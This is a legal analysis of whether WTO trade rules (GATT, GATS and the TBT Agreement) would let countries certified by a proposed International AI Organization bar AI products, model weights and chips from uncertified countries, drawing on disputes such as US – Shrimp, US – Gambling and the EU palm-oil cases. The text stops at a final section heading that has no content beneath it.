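# Whether trade law permits barring AI products and inputs from uncertified countries

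## The proposed import ban and the rules against discrimination

More than 160 governments use the World Trade Organization (WTO) to maintain common trade rules and settle disputes about them. Its oldest agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), covers goods. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) covers product regulations, standards and testing. Each member owes the duties in these agreements to every other member, and a later treaty with some members does not release it from its duties to the others.

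That last point bears on a plan to govern artificial intelligence through trade. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO), which does not yet exist, to certify countries for their oversight of AI. Certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified ones. Could a WTO member lawfully refuse those imports?

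### The proposal and its legal appendix

The IAIO would certify whole countries and leave firms and models to each country's own regulator. It would check whether a country had written the international standards into its laws and whether its regulators could enforce them. One template for this is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that assesses countries' controls on money laundering. Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set of standards, under which a country would license AI models trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ operations, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than, say, 1,000 specialised chips.

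To enforce certification through trade, each certified country would pass a law admitting AI products only if every country in the supply chain holds a certificate. Trager and colleagues mostly describe this law as a ban on imports, but in one place as a limit on "import or sale", and the difference matters under the GATT. They also extend the rule from finished products to "precursors" such as chips.

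Adopting the ban could itself become a condition of certification, after some lead time. International agreements usually depend on some state volunteering to punish violators, and each state would rather another did it. With this condition, certified states would enforce the ban by default and would have to act together to stop. Trager and colleagues concede that such an agreement would take more political will to launch and could collapse if one key market left. The condition would also create a legal problem, because a country that lost a WTO case over the ban could comply with the ruling only by putting its certificate at risk.

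In a two-page appendix, Trager and colleagues judge these controls "prima facie" compatible with international trade law. They rely on four premises:

- WTO law reaches AI. They call this debatable and assume it on the strength of earlier rulings about new technologies.
- The general exceptions, which excuse measures taken for aims such as protecting life or health, are available, and so are the security exceptions.
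- IAIO standards would satisfy the TBT Agreement, which favours rules that follow international standards.
- The ban would pass the "necessity test" that WTO adjudicators apply under the general exceptions, provided that it actually reduces the risks.

The appendix does not discuss GATT Article XI, which forbids import bans, and it cites Articles I and III, on discrimination, only in footnotes. Trager and colleagues therefore argue that an exception applies without first examining whether the ban would breach these rules. In a WTO case, the complaining country must first show a breach, and only then does the defending country have to prove that an exception covers it.

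*US – Gambling*, a complaint by Antigua and Barbuda against American laws on remote betting, shows both steps. The United States Trade Representative's case history, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, records that the WTO's Appellate Body set aside the findings on eight state laws because Antigua had not made out a case against them. Antigua did make out a case against three federal laws, and the United States then had to justify them.

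### Four refusals

Suppose that countries A and C hold IAIO certificates, that country B does not, and that all three belong to the WTO. B's rights come from its WTO membership, and staying out of the IAIO takes none of them away. Country A refuses four things:

- a medical device made in B that runs a model trained in B;
- the same device made in C around B's model;
- B's model itself, offered over the internet;
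- a specialised chip made in B.

The devices and the chip are goods. A hospital in A that sends scans to a server in B and gets back a reading is buying a service, which trade lawyers call mode 1, or cross-border supply. The transaction is harder to classify if the firm in B lets the hospital download the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model behaves. The hospital then has a file that it keeps and runs on its own machines, much like software that used to come on a disc.

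WTO members have never agreed how to classify such a download, and in 1998 they gave electronic commerce to both the goods council and the services council (Jose, *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, 2026). India and South Africa have listed software, films and music as digitised goods. Indonesia created a tariff heading for software and other digital goods sent electronically, with a duty of zero. The EU has long maintained that electronic transmissions can include services under the GATS. A downloaded book might be a good, a service or a hybrid, according to the World Trade Institute's *WTO Moratorium for Tariffs on Electronic Transmissions from Nostalgia to Pragmatism* (2026).

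For 28 years, WTO members mostly avoided the classification question by agreeing not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. That moratorium lapsed in March 2026, and a later two-day meeting of the WTO's General Council ended without a decision on it, as Law360 reported in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. The lapse concerns duties, so it neither permits nor forbids a ban, but members can no longer use the moratorium to put off classification.

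Country A's obligations depend heavily on whether weights are goods or services. The GATT's ban on import prohibitions applies to every product, so if weights are goods, A must justify refusing them regardless of its commitments. The GATS duties to open a market and to treat foreign suppliers no less favorably than local ones apply only in sectors that a member has chosen to open, so if weights are a service, A may have made no relevant commitment.

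Putting the weights on a physical drive might settle whether they are a good, though commentators have doubted that everything tangible is a good. In *Appellate Body Ruling in China–Publications and Audiovisual Products*, Roessler discusses a paper lottery ticket, which could be a good or merely part of a lottery service.

### A foreign country's laws as a condition of entry

Under the most-favoured-nation rule in GATT Article I, a member that gives an advantage to a product from one country must give it "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product from every other member. Country A admits medical devices from C but refuses them from B because of how B's government oversees AI.

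A GATT panel ruled on a very similar scheme in 1952. Belgium put a 7.5 per cent levy on foreign goods bought by its public bodies, but exempted goods from countries with a comparable system of family allowances. Under a royal order, the foreign law had to make all or most employers pay contributions of at least 80 per cent of the Belgian level, and a ministry decided which countries qualified. Luxembourg, the Netherlands, France, Italy, Sweden and the United Kingdom had the exemption. Denmark and Norway did not, and they complained. In GATT's *Report on Belgian Family Allowances* (1952), the panel held that the exemption had to go to all parties unconditionally and that the content of their family-allowance systems was "irrelevant". Country A's scheme has the same structure, with AI oversight in place of family allowances and the IAIO in place of the ministry.

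The precedent is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. The panel thought that the member governments would find it difficult to reach "a very definite ruling", and it relied partly on the spirit of the agreement. The meaning of "unconditionally" is also uncertain. In some older trade treaties, a "conditional" clause meant that a third country had to offer a concession of its own in return for one, so the drafters of 1947 may have wanted only to rule out that kind of bargain. Charnovitz (2005), in *Belgian Family Allowances and the challenge of origin-based discrimination*, asks whether the panel read the word correctly in light of earlier practice, but concludes that Belgium would still lose today.

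Later rulings narrowed the point but did not help A much. In *Canada – Autos* (2000), a WTO panel accepted that a member may attach conditions to an advantage, so long as they do not discriminate between like products by origin. *EC – Seal Products* (2014) concerned an EU ban on seal products with an exception for those from seals hunted by indigenous communities. According to the WTO's summary of the case, the EU breached Article I because it did not give Canadian and Norwegian products the same market access as those from Greenland.

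Country A would reply that any country can earn a certificate, but Belgium could have made the same argument. The EU's condition at least depended on who had hunted the seal. A's is harder to defend because it depends on which country the product comes from, and a firm in B cannot meet it until B's government changes the law.

### An import ban or a rule about sales

Article XI forbids "prohibitions or restrictions other than duties, taxes or other charges" on imports. One reason, according to *Quantitative Restrictions* by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), is that an exporter can overcome a tariff by lowering its price enough but cannot overcome a ban that way. A complainant need not prove discrimination, so Country A would be in breach even if it barred medical devices from every country.

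The nearest precedent is *US – Shrimp*. The United States barred shrimp from countries it had not certified for protecting sea turtles, and in 1998 a WTO panel found that the ban breached Article XI. The dispute then moved to the general exceptions, and country A should expect its own case to be decided under them.

A has one way around Article XI. The GATT has separate rules for importation and for products that have already been imported. A 1984 panel on Canada's investment law drew this distinction in a passage reproduced by the NUS Centre for International Law (2021). Article III, the national-treatment rule, covers products already in the market and requires only that a member treat imports no less favourably than like domestic products. Under a note to Article III, a law covering both imported and domestic products remains an internal law even if customs officers enforce it at the border.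 For example, a country that outlaws the sale of flammable toys may stop them at the port.

The wording of A's statute therefore matters. A law that forbids only the import of devices containing uncertified AI has no equivalent restriction on domestic products, so Article XI applies. A law that forbids anyone to sell such devices also applies to a manufacturer in A that has licensed B's model, and A can then claim that it is regulating its whole market.

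That claim is weakest for the chip. A is certified, so no chip made there comes from an uncertified country, and a "sales rule" against uncertified chips would have no domestic product to apply to. The claim also conflicts with the finding of a 1991 GATT panel on American tuna imports that the note to Article III covers rules about the product itself, not rules about how producers make it. But the GATT's members never adopted that panel's report, and WTO adjudicators later examined the EU's seal rules under Article III even though those rules depended on who hunted the seal and why. A could therefore make the argument, though it might not succeed. Even if it did, the ban would face a different test, which A could still fail, and would still have to comply with Article I.

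### Like products and how producers make them

Articles I and III prohibit discrimination only between like products. In 1970 a GATT working party named three criteria for likeness: the products' properties, their end uses and consumers' tastes. Later panels added tariff classification. Adjudicators weigh all four as evidence of how closely the products compete. In *EC – Asbestos* (2001) the Appellate Body decided that health risks count as part of this evidence, because toxicity is a physical property and buyers care about it.

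Country A would rely on *Asbestos*. It would argue that a diagnostic model trained without oversight may fail in ways that a supervised one does not, and that hospitals would prefer the supervised one if they knew this. The argument is reasonable for a particular model but poorly suited to a certificate for countries, because B's model may have passed every test that A's regulator sets, and a model trained in A may have failed them. If two devices read the same scans equally well and hospitals use them interchangeably, the certificate alone is a poor reason to call them unlike.

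A might instead rely on how the model was made. Trade lawyers distinguish process and production methods that leave a trace in the product, such as using pesticide on fruit, from those that leave none, such as a fishing technique that kills turtles. Some argue that methods that leave no trace cannot make products unlike, because otherwise every large importer could impose its own social policy on its suppliers. Others argue that the GATT's text draws no such distinction and that many consumers care how producers work. Trager and colleagues say only that the exceptions can "arguably" extend to such methods. The Appellate Body left the related question under the TBT Agreement undecided in *EC – Seal Products*, as the WTO's summary shows.

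Training data and safety training shape what a model does, so they leave a trace in the product, even if it is hard to find, while a data-centre licence leaves none. But even a generous ruling on production methods would not save the import ban. A country's certificate does not describe how any particular developer works, so the ban shuts out careful laboratories in B along with careless ones.

### Services and each country's promises

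The GATS applies the same protections differently. Its most-favoured-nation rule, Article II, covers all services, including those in sectors a member never opened to foreigners. Members could list exemptions when the agreement took effect, and more than 90 still maintain some, according to teaching materials from the Jean Monnet Program (2025). Country A could not simply add an exemption for AI today.

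On its face, A's refusal of the online model breaches Article II, since A lets suppliers in C offer the same thing. *Argentina – Financial Services* (2016) gives A some room to argue that the services are not "like". In that case, Argentina treated services from countries that did not share tax information worse than services from countries that did. The panel found the services like by reason of their origin, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding because the panel had not established that Argentina was distinguishing by origin alone. On this reasoning, a country's regulatory system might affect whether its services compete with those of other countries. B would then have to prove likeness with evidence about the market, which should not be hard for two models that do the same job for the same hospitals.

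A member's obligations on market access (Article XVI) and national treatment (Article XVII) depend on its schedule, the list of sectors it agreed to open. Jose notes that many developing countries made few commitments on cross-border supply. Such a country could refuse B's model without breaching either article. For a country with broader commitments, the question is whether its schedule entries, mostly written in the 1990s, cover AI.

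Services commitments made before modern AI existed probably cover AI services. In *China – Publications*, China had barred foreign-invested firms from distributing sound recordings electronically and maintained that its schedule covered only physical copies. The dispute was partly about whether this breached national treatment, and the Appellate Body largely upheld the panel's findings against China, as National Chengchi University (2010) reports. In the WTO's *China* report (2009), it reasoned that terms like "sound recording" and "distribution" are generic enough for their reach to change over time. The panel in *US – Gambling* had reached a similar conclusion through what it called technological neutrality, the idea that a commitment to admit a service covers every means of delivering it, whether post, telephone or internet. A country that opened its data processing market in 1995 would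 therefore struggle to argue that its commitment excludes neural networks because nobody sold them then.

However, neutrality does not determine which entry applies. A model that reads scans could be classified as a computer service or a medical one, and A may have opened only the first.

If A did open the relevant sector, the ruling in *US – Gambling* counts against its ban. Article XVI forbids limits on the number of suppliers "in the form of numerical quotas". The United States argued that its laws contained no numbers and merely prohibited an activity. The WTO Appellate Body answered that zero is a quantity, and that banning even one means of cross-border delivery amounts to a quota of zero. This reasoning has been widely criticized. Regan argues in *A Gambling Paradox* that a ban which applies to everyone regardless of origin is not a quota at all. That criticism does little to help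 A, because A's ban does depend on origin. The negotiators' 1993 guidelines, on which the Appellate Body relied, gave nationality requirements for suppliers as an example of a zero quota.

### How likely a breach is in each case

A's ban on the chip almost certainly breaches trade law. The chip is a good, it competes directly with chips from certified countries, and A's rule has no domestic counterpart, so Articles XI and I both apply.

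The case of the device made in B is nearly as clear. If A bans only imports, it breaches Article XI. If A rewrites the ban as a rule on sales, it must defend under Article III how it treats B's devices compared with its own, and explain under Article I why it admits C's devices but not B's.

Of the goods A might bar, the device that C builds around B's model is the one A has the best chance of defending its rule on. C has presumably passed the same law and is unlikely to sue, but B could bring the case itself. In *EC – Bananas III* (1997), the Appellate Body let the United States complain about banana rules although it exported hardly any bananas. The structure of the rule helps A, because C's manufacturer can sell in A by switching models, and a manufacturer in A that uses B's model faces the same refusal. If the rule truly covers sales as well as imports, A could argue that it treats the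 two manufacturers alike, and that under Article I it distinguishes between components and not between exporting countries. B would answer that A objects to the component only because of its nationality. A breach is likely if A bans only imports, but it is an open question if A also bans sales.

Barring the model offered over the internet would probably breach Article II of the GATS, unless the argument about likeness that *Argentina – Financial Services* left open succeeds. It would also likely breach Articles XVI and XVII if A has opened the sector without reservations, but could not breach them if A has not opened it. If a panel decides that downloaded weights are goods, refusing them would fall under Article XI of the GATT, as refusing the chip does, and A could no longer rely on a gap in its services schedule.

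## Certifying products and certifying countries

Trager and colleagues expect IAIO standards to satisfy the TBT Agreement. Country A has good reason to want its rule judged under that agreement, because a government's reasons for treating like products differently help determine whether it has discriminated at all, whereas under the GATT they matter mostly when it claims an exception. But the TBT Agreement has no list of general exceptions, so A probably could not fall back on one if its rule were found to breach the agreement. A panel can also apply both agreements to the same rule, and complying with the TBT Agreement does not cure a breach of GATT Article XI.

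### Whether a country's oversight is a product characteristic

Annex 1 of the TBT Agreement defines a technical regulation as a mandatory document that "lays down product characteristics or their related processes and production methods". A standard is similar but voluntary. A conformity assessment procedure is any procedure used, directly or indirectly, to determine whether a product meets the requirements of a technical regulation or standard. The agreement applies only to goods, so it does not cover A's refusal of the online model if that model is a service.

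A's rule is mandatory and applies to a group of products that customs officers can identify. It is less clear whether "made under adequate AI oversight" describes a product. In *EC – Seal Products*, the Appellate Body found that the EU's seal rules, taken as a whole, did not lay down product characteristics, which suggests that A's rule would not either.

Two later disputes suggest the opposite. When they began, an EU directive required at least 14 per cent of the energy used in transport to come from renewable sources by 2030 (the EU has since raised this target). Biofuel made from food crops could meet only part of the target. Biofuel from crops with a high risk of pushing farming into forests and wetlands was to count for less each year, and not at all after 2030. Only palm oil was classed as high-risk, and Malaysia and Indonesia brought complaints.

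The EU argued that its rules did not regulate the fuel itself because they concerned the effects of growing a crop. A WTO panel disagreed in its 2024 report on Malaysia's complaint. It reasoned that being made from a particular raw material is a product characteristic, and that the land-use criteria were an intermediate step in choosing the raw material. It therefore did not need to decide whether the rules also laid down production methods. According to the 2025 WTO panel report on Indonesia's complaint, the rules were mandatory even though palm-oil fuel remained legal to sell, because hardly anyone in the EU would buy biofuel that did not count towards the targets. The rules therefore controlled access to the part of the market that mattered.

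The EU accepted the outcome but not this reasoning. In *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2025* (2025), published by its diplomatic service (EEAS), the EU called the panel's approach to product characteristics "unduly broad" and reserved the right to contest it in another case.

Of A's four refusals, its refusal of the device that C builds around B's model best fits the palm-oil reasoning. The model is an input, and the IAIO's criteria could be the intermediate step that determines which inputs A rejects. But "a model from B" identifies only where the model came from, whereas palm oil is a distinct substance wherever it is produced. A's refusal of the chip fits less well, because A's objection has nothing to do with what the chip contains. A panel would probably treat that refusal as a simple import ban under the GATT.

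A could not easily avoid the TBT Agreement by softening its rule. If it allowed the sale of uncertified devices but forbade health insurers to pay for them, the rule could still be a technical regulation under the reasoning in Indonesia's case. The agreement excludes governments' own purchasing specifications, so it would not apply if A's state hospitals refused to buy B's devices. A might then have duties under the separate Agreement on Government Procurement, which binds only the WTO members that have joined it.

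### Equal treatment and the reasons for a distinction

Article 2.1 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires governments to give imports treatment "no less favourable" than they give like products made at home or in any other country. Read literally, this would prohibit many ordinary safety rules, since any rule that excludes some products hurts the countries that make them. Adjudicators therefore ask whether the harm to imports stems exclusively from a "legitimate regulatory distinction", and whether the government has drawn and applied that distinction even-handedly.

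The palm-oil panels applied this test leniently. The EU classed a crop as high-risk if its planted area had grown by more than 1 per cent and more than 100,000 hectares a year since 2008, and if more than 10 per cent of that growth was on carbon-rich land. By the European Commission's figures, 45 per cent of palm oil's expansion was into forests and 23 per cent into wetlands, compared with 8 per cent and zero for soybeans. The complainants objected that the method ignored the total amount of land cleared, but the panels asked only whether the EU had a reasonable basis for the method. Shimizu (2026) concludes in *EU – Palm Oil* that future climate measures are less likely to fail if the government can show some rational basis for them.

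Country A would benefit from the same leniency. It might not need to calculate how much danger a model from an uncertified country adds, but it would need evidence that a lack of national oversight is a reasonable indicator of danger. Evidence about accidents, stolen model weights or untested releases in countries with weak regulators would help, but merely stating that B has not joined the IAIO would not.

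One panellist in each case would have ruled against the EU more broadly. Soybean cultivation had been expanding by about 3.2 million hectares a year and palm cultivation by about 0.7 million, so singling out palm oil looked arbitrary. The panellist also gave weight to a European Parliament resolution that promoted oils from "domestically cultivated" rape and sunflower seeds. If A's ministers present the import ban as support for A's own AI laboratories, B will likewise quote them as evidence against the ban.

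Even under the lenient test, the EU lost on how it ran the scheme. It had not reviewed its data in time, and its rules for certifying individual consignments of palm-oil fuel as low-risk were vague and incomplete. The IAIO could easily repeat the first mistake. If B passes a strong AI law and funds a competent regulator, but the IAIO does not reassess B for three years, A will exclude B's products based on outdated information. A's position is worse than the EU's on the second point, because a careful laboratory in B has no route to an exemption, while palm-oil producers had at least a defective one.

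### Testing the device instead

Article 2.2 forbids technical regulations that restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks of not meeting it. The objectives it lists include national security and human health or safety, so A would have little trouble naming one. B would then propose a less restrictive measure that achieves the objective equally well. Malaysia suggested six alternatives to the EU's rules and Indonesia eight, including certification by public authorities and labels at the petrol pump, but neither country persuaded the panels.

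B can propose a more obvious alternative, which is for A to test the device. Whether testing would be enough depends on what A is trying to prevent. If A fears that the device will misread scans, a clinical trial and an audit of the model would address that danger directly, and a country's certificate would add little.

A's stronger argument is that the danger arises in B. A developer there might train a model that helps people make weapons, or let thieves copy it, and testing a medical device in A would not prevent either. Refusing B's exports might help prevent both by putting pressure on B's government. The EU made a related argument about palm oil when it said that emissions abroad affect its own territory because climate change is global.

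However, this argument fits some of A's refusals better than others. Specialised chips are directly connected to large training runs, though banning imports of them from B would not stop B from using them at home. A small model that reads scans may fall far below the 10²⁴ operations at which Trager and colleagues suggest licensing should begin. A would be excluding a product that even a certified country might not require a licence for, in order to influence how B treats quite different products. The general exceptions require a similar weighing of a measure's benefits against its alternatives, so A's case would have the same weakness under them.

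### Whether the IAIO could set international standards

Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement requires members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that pursues a listed objective and follows such a standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. B could rebut this presumption with evidence, and it would help A only on necessity, not against a claim of discrimination under Article 2.1.

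The IAIO must also qualify as an international body, which the agreement defines as one open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. That definition decided part of *US – Tuna II* (2012), in which Mexico challenged American rules on "dolphin-safe" labels and argued that the United States should have used the standard of a regional dolphin-conservation agreement, the AIDCP. New countries could join the AIDCP only by invitation. Mexico called the invitation a formality, but the Appellate Body found no proof that a WTO member would automatically receive one after expressing interest, because the existing parties had to decide to issue it. The AIDCP standard was therefore not a relevant international standard. *Tuna* (2012), a commentary on the ruling, argues that the WTO itself is not an open international body by this definition.

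A founding club of like-minded governments could fail for the same reason. If existing members vote on each applicant, the IAIO resembles the AIDCP. If only certified countries may join, the countries that the standards exclude have no say in writing them. The IAIO could avoid both problems by opening its standard-setting work to every WTO member and deciding on certificates separately. It would have to do so early, because a 2000 decision by the WTO's TBT committee calls for openness at every stage of a standard's development. Founders who write the rules first and admit others later would take a legal risk. However, open drafting could also let governments that oppose strict oversight try to weaken the standards from within.

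Another obstacle, besides membership, is that a standard under the TBT Agreement concerns products or their related production methods, while much of what the IAIO would assess concerns statutes and the competence of regulators. For example, a rule that developers must test a model for certain failures before release could be a product standard, but a rule that a country's regulator must have enough staff to enforce such tests is hard to describe that way.

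The IAIO would also have competitors. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission have run a joint committee on AI standards since 2017, and B might argue that A should have used that committee's standards. Indonesia made a similar argument against the EU, citing four ISO standards on environmental assessment. Indonesia said these standards left out the land-use effects that concerned the EU. The EU replied that the standards therefore did not address its problem, and Indonesia's claim failed. A could give the same answer if the committee's standards cover how a company manages AI but not how a state supervises it.

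### Access to testing and recognition of foreign approvals

When a country requires proof that a product complies, Article 5 gives foreign suppliers access to the assessment, including the right to have their products assessed, on terms no less favourable than those for domestic suppliers or suppliers from other countries "in a comparable situation". The palm-oil panels treated the EU's low-risk certification as a conformity assessment procedure and found that its defects created unnecessary obstacles to trade.

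If an IAIO certificate is also a conformity assessment procedure, A has a serious problem under Article 5, because only B's government can apply for one. A might reply that suppliers in supervised and unsupervised countries are not in a comparable situation, but B's device may have the same design, records and test results as its competitors. If the certificate is not a conformity assessment procedure, Article 5 does not apply, but A can no longer argue that it is merely checking products.

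The TBT Agreement lets governments distinguish between foreign systems they trust and those they do not. Under Article 2.7, members are to consider accepting other countries' regulations as equivalent to their own. Article 6 requires them to accept foreign test results "whenever possible" if they are satisfied with the quality of the assessment, and encourages mutual recognition agreements. A could therefore accept test reports from laboratories in C and reject those from B. B's manufacturer would then have to pay for another test in A. Under the import ban, it could not sell the device even after passing that test.

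Article VII of the GATS permits something similar for services. A may recognise licences that C has granted to its AI suppliers without recognising B's. But A must give other members an adequate opportunity to negotiate a comparable arrangement or to show that their own approvals should be recognised, and it may not use recognition to discriminate between countries. An IAIO open to all would help A meet these conditions, especially as Article VII says that recognition should preferably be based on multilaterally agreed criteria. Recognition spares a supplier from proving again what its home regulator has already checked, but it does not obviously justify refusing to examine suppliers from countries whose licences A does not recognise. A would have a stronger legal case if B's company could apply directly for A's licence.

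A also has procedural duties. If no relevant international standard exists and a proposed rule may significantly affect trade, A must notify other members while it can still change the rule, and must consider their comments. The EU breached these duties in both palm-oil cases. A can easily satisfy them as long as it does not first promise the IAIO to adopt a fixed text.

### The EU AI Act and decisions on data protection

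The EU AI Act covers many of the same risks by assessing products, regardless of how their home country regulates AI. A company outside the EU that wants to sell a "high-risk" AI system there must meet the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. It must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU and complete a conformity assessment, which is either an internal check or a review by an independent body. The importer must then verify that the assessment, technical documents and conformity mark are in place.

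A foreign country's status mainly affects who may do the testing. Under Article 39 of the Act, assessment bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU may do the same work as European ones if they meet equivalent requirements. A company from a country without an agreement can't use an assessment body at home, but it can use one in the EU. If A copied this design, the manufacturer in B would have a way into A's market.

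The Act's bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The 2026 amendments, known as the digital omnibus, postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety laws.

Even this approach may conflict with WTO law. Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, found that the Act's rules on prohibited systems could conflict with both agreements. The palm-oil rulings strengthen the case that the Act is a technical regulation, though it remains arguable whether a system's level of risk is a product characteristic. The prohibitions Soprana studied apply wherever a developer is based. A's ban would face the same objections and also a claim that it discriminates by country.

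The EU's law on personal data comes closer to A's approach. The European Commission can decide that a foreign country protects such data adequately, after examining the country's legislation, supervisory authority and government access to data. Companies may then send personal data there without further safeguards. Like an IAIO certificate, this "adequacy decision" is an assessment of a whole national system.

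A company in a country without an adequacy decision can still receive European data through other means, such as Commission-approved contract terms. These can be expensive and may fail if local surveillance law overrides the contract, but they give an individual company a chance to show that it will protect the data. Country A could add a similar route to its ban by admitting B's device if the developer accepted outside audits and gave A's regulator access to its training records. The ban would then become a presumption against products from B, and A could defend that presumption much more easily under Articles 2.1 and 2.2.

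### Source code and other digital trade rules

Another kind of trade rule may restrict such audits. Some recent trade agreements forbid governments to demand a program's source code as a condition of importing or selling the program. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement also protects algorithms expressed in the code, but lets regulators and courts require access for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, with safeguards against disclosure. Whether model weights count as source code or an algorithm is unsettled.

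China raised the same concern about the AI Act at the WTO in 2022 and asked the EU to remove regulators' power to obtain source code. The EU answered that regulators would have to give reasons and needed this power to check high-risk systems. If A has accepted a source-code clause towards B, it should likewise limit its demands for code to particular inspections. The ban would not breach the clause, because it does not require anyone to disclose code. But A could not use the clause to justify the ban, since the clause's exception lets A inspect individual products.

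The United States has objected to European digital regulation more generally. In December 2025, the Office of the United States Trade Representative accused the EU of discriminating against American service companies and threatened fees or restrictions on European ones. Such complaints do not change A's obligations, but they show that a powerful country in B's position might retaliate without waiting for a WTO ruling, even against rules that apply to companies of every nationality.

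The WTO moratorium on electronic duties lapsed after countries including the United States and Brazil failed to agree on terms, according to GTR's *Breakaway group of WTO members adopts first global digital trade rules*. A could now consider taxing downloads of B's model. But a duty on B's models alone would face the same most-favoured-nation rules as a ban, whether the weights are goods or services.

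On 28 March 2026, 66 WTO members adopted interim arrangements for an E-Commerce Agreement that prohibits customs duties on electronic transmissions between its parties. These members account for about 70 per cent of world trade, according to DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), a joint release from Australia, Japan and Singapore. The agreement takes effect after 45 of them have formally accepted it, and binds only those that have. It also covers electronic contracts, consumer protection and personal data, but has no clause on source code, which the negotiators set aside after the United States withdrew its support. If both A and B accepted the agreement, A could not put a customs duty on B's downloads, and nothing in the main provisions would authorise A to ban them.

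Supporters of the E-Commerce Agreement turned to interim arrangements because other members had twice blocked its addition to the WTO rulebook, as Free Malaysia Today reported in *WTO members launch first baseline digital trade rules despite opposition* (2026). The founders of the IAIO could also proceed without the whole membership. But while parties to the E-Commerce Agreement mostly accept extra duties towards one another and leave outsiders' existing rights intact, certified countries would be withdrawing market access from outsiders, including B, which would not have agreed to give it up.

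## The general exceptions for safety and public morals

Most of country A's refusals probably breach the GATT or the GATS, so A needs an exception. The general exceptions, in GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV, set a two-step test. First, A's measure must serve a listed aim and, for the aims relevant here, be "necessary" to it. Second, A must satisfy the chapeau, the opening paragraph, which forbids "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail" and disguised restrictions on trade.

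A rule that depends on foreign governments' policies can qualify for the general exceptions. The first *US – Shrimp* panel had found that such rules could not, but the WTO Appellate Body reversed that finding in 1998. It reasoned that many of the measures the exceptions cover depend on foreign governments' policies, and that the panel's reading would have made most of the exceptions useless. A's certificate requirement is therefore not unlawful in principle, and whether it qualifies depends on how A designs and runs it.

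### The aims that A could plead

Both agreements list the protection of human life and health among their general exceptions. That aim includes protecting people from a device that misreads scans and from a model that helps someone make a weapon. Trager and colleagues warn that criminals could use AI to design a biological or chemical agent in one place and release it far away.

Both agreements also list public morals, meaning a community's standards of right and wrong. In *EC – Seal Products*, the panel asked whether the moral concern existed in the EU and whether it was a matter of public morals under the EU's own values. Shang and Du's *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* applies this test to trade sanctions against harmful uses of AI, such as racial profiling. It concludes that concerns about fundamental rights or national security would very likely qualify, and that a government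 could prove them with its constitution or parliamentary records.

Shang and Du's conclusion does not fully support A, because they assume that the sanction is necessary and satisfies the chapeau, which are the hardest parts of A's case. They also have in mind sanctions against a government that abuses AI, whereas B may not have abused AI and may only lack a certificate.

The GATS adds an exception for public order, which the GATT does not list. A footnote limits this exception to genuine and sufficiently serious threats to a fundamental interest of society. In *US – Gambling*, the United States pointed to money laundering, fraud and gambling by children, and the WTO Appellate Body upheld the finding that these concerns fell under public morals, public order or both. A could make a similar argument about AI systems that commit fraud or manipulate elections, but only to defend refusing the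 online model, and only if that model is a service.

### Enforcing an agreement against another country

GATT Article XX(d) excuses measures necessary "to secure compliance with laws or regulations" that are themselves consistent with the GATT. Under *Mexico – Soft Drinks* (2006), A cannot use this exception to enforce the IAIO's standards. Mexico had taxed drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar and defended the taxes as a way to make the United States honour the North American Free Trade Agreement. The WTO Appellate Body held that "laws or regulations" means rules in the legal system of the country that claims the exception, not another country's treaty obligations. Otherwise, WTO panels would have to decide whether countries had broken treaties outside the WTO.

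B has a stronger position than the United States because B never joined the IAIO and has no obligations to it. Even if B joined and later broke the rules, A could not use Article XX(d) to punish B.

A could still write IAIO standards into its own law, because the Appellate Body accepted that international rules count under Article XX(d) once they form part of domestic law. If A required a licence for every advanced model sold there, whatever its origin, the exception might cover border checks for unlicensed models. It would not cover a ban on imports from uncertified countries, because the law being enforced must itself comply with the GATT.

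### Whether the ban is necessary

To decide whether a measure is necessary, adjudicators weigh the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim and how much it restricts trade, then compare it with less restrictive alternatives. *Korea – Beef* (2000), an early source of this test, concerned a rule requiring shops to sell imported and Korean beef separately. Korea said the rule stopped retailers from passing off one as the other. But it policed similar frauds with inspections, record-keeping and fines, and it could not show why those would not work for beef.

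The complaining country must name the alternatives, as the WTO Appellate Body explained in *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007). The defending country can answer that an alternative would not reach the level of protection it has chosen, or is not "reasonably available" because of prohibitive costs or technical difficulties. Negotiation does not count as an alternative. In *US – Gambling*, the panel faulted the United States for not consulting Antigua before restricting online betting, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding. B therefore cannot defeat A's claim of necessity just by arguing that A should have negotiated, although negotiation does matter under the chapeau.

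*Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* is the most useful of these cases for A, because an import ban passed the necessity test. Brazil barred retreaded tyres, which have a shorter life than new ones, to reduce the piles of waste tyres where mosquitoes carrying dengue and malaria breed. The European Communities proposed landfill, stockpiling, incineration and recycling as alternatives. The Appellate Body agreed that the first three carried health risks of their own and that recycling cost too much to absorb enough tyres. Brazil did not have to quantify the ban's contribution, and it was enough that the ban was a key part of a wider strategy and was likely to make a material contribution.

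Trager and colleagues predict that an effective ban would pass. They think it safe to assume that the aim is important, and they argue that protecting lives weighs heavily in favour of even a restrictive measure. They concede that how much the ban contributes to its aim, and whether alternatives are available, depend on its design.

Even a fully effective ban fails if a milder measure would work as well. Effectiveness is also harder to prove here than in Brazil's case, where every retreaded tyre kept out was one fewer to dispose of. Keeping out B's scan-reading device prevents misread scans only if the device is bad, and it makes B's laboratories safer only if B's government responds by regulating them. The ban's contribution would be easier to show if the certified countries made up most of B's export market.

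### Testing each product instead

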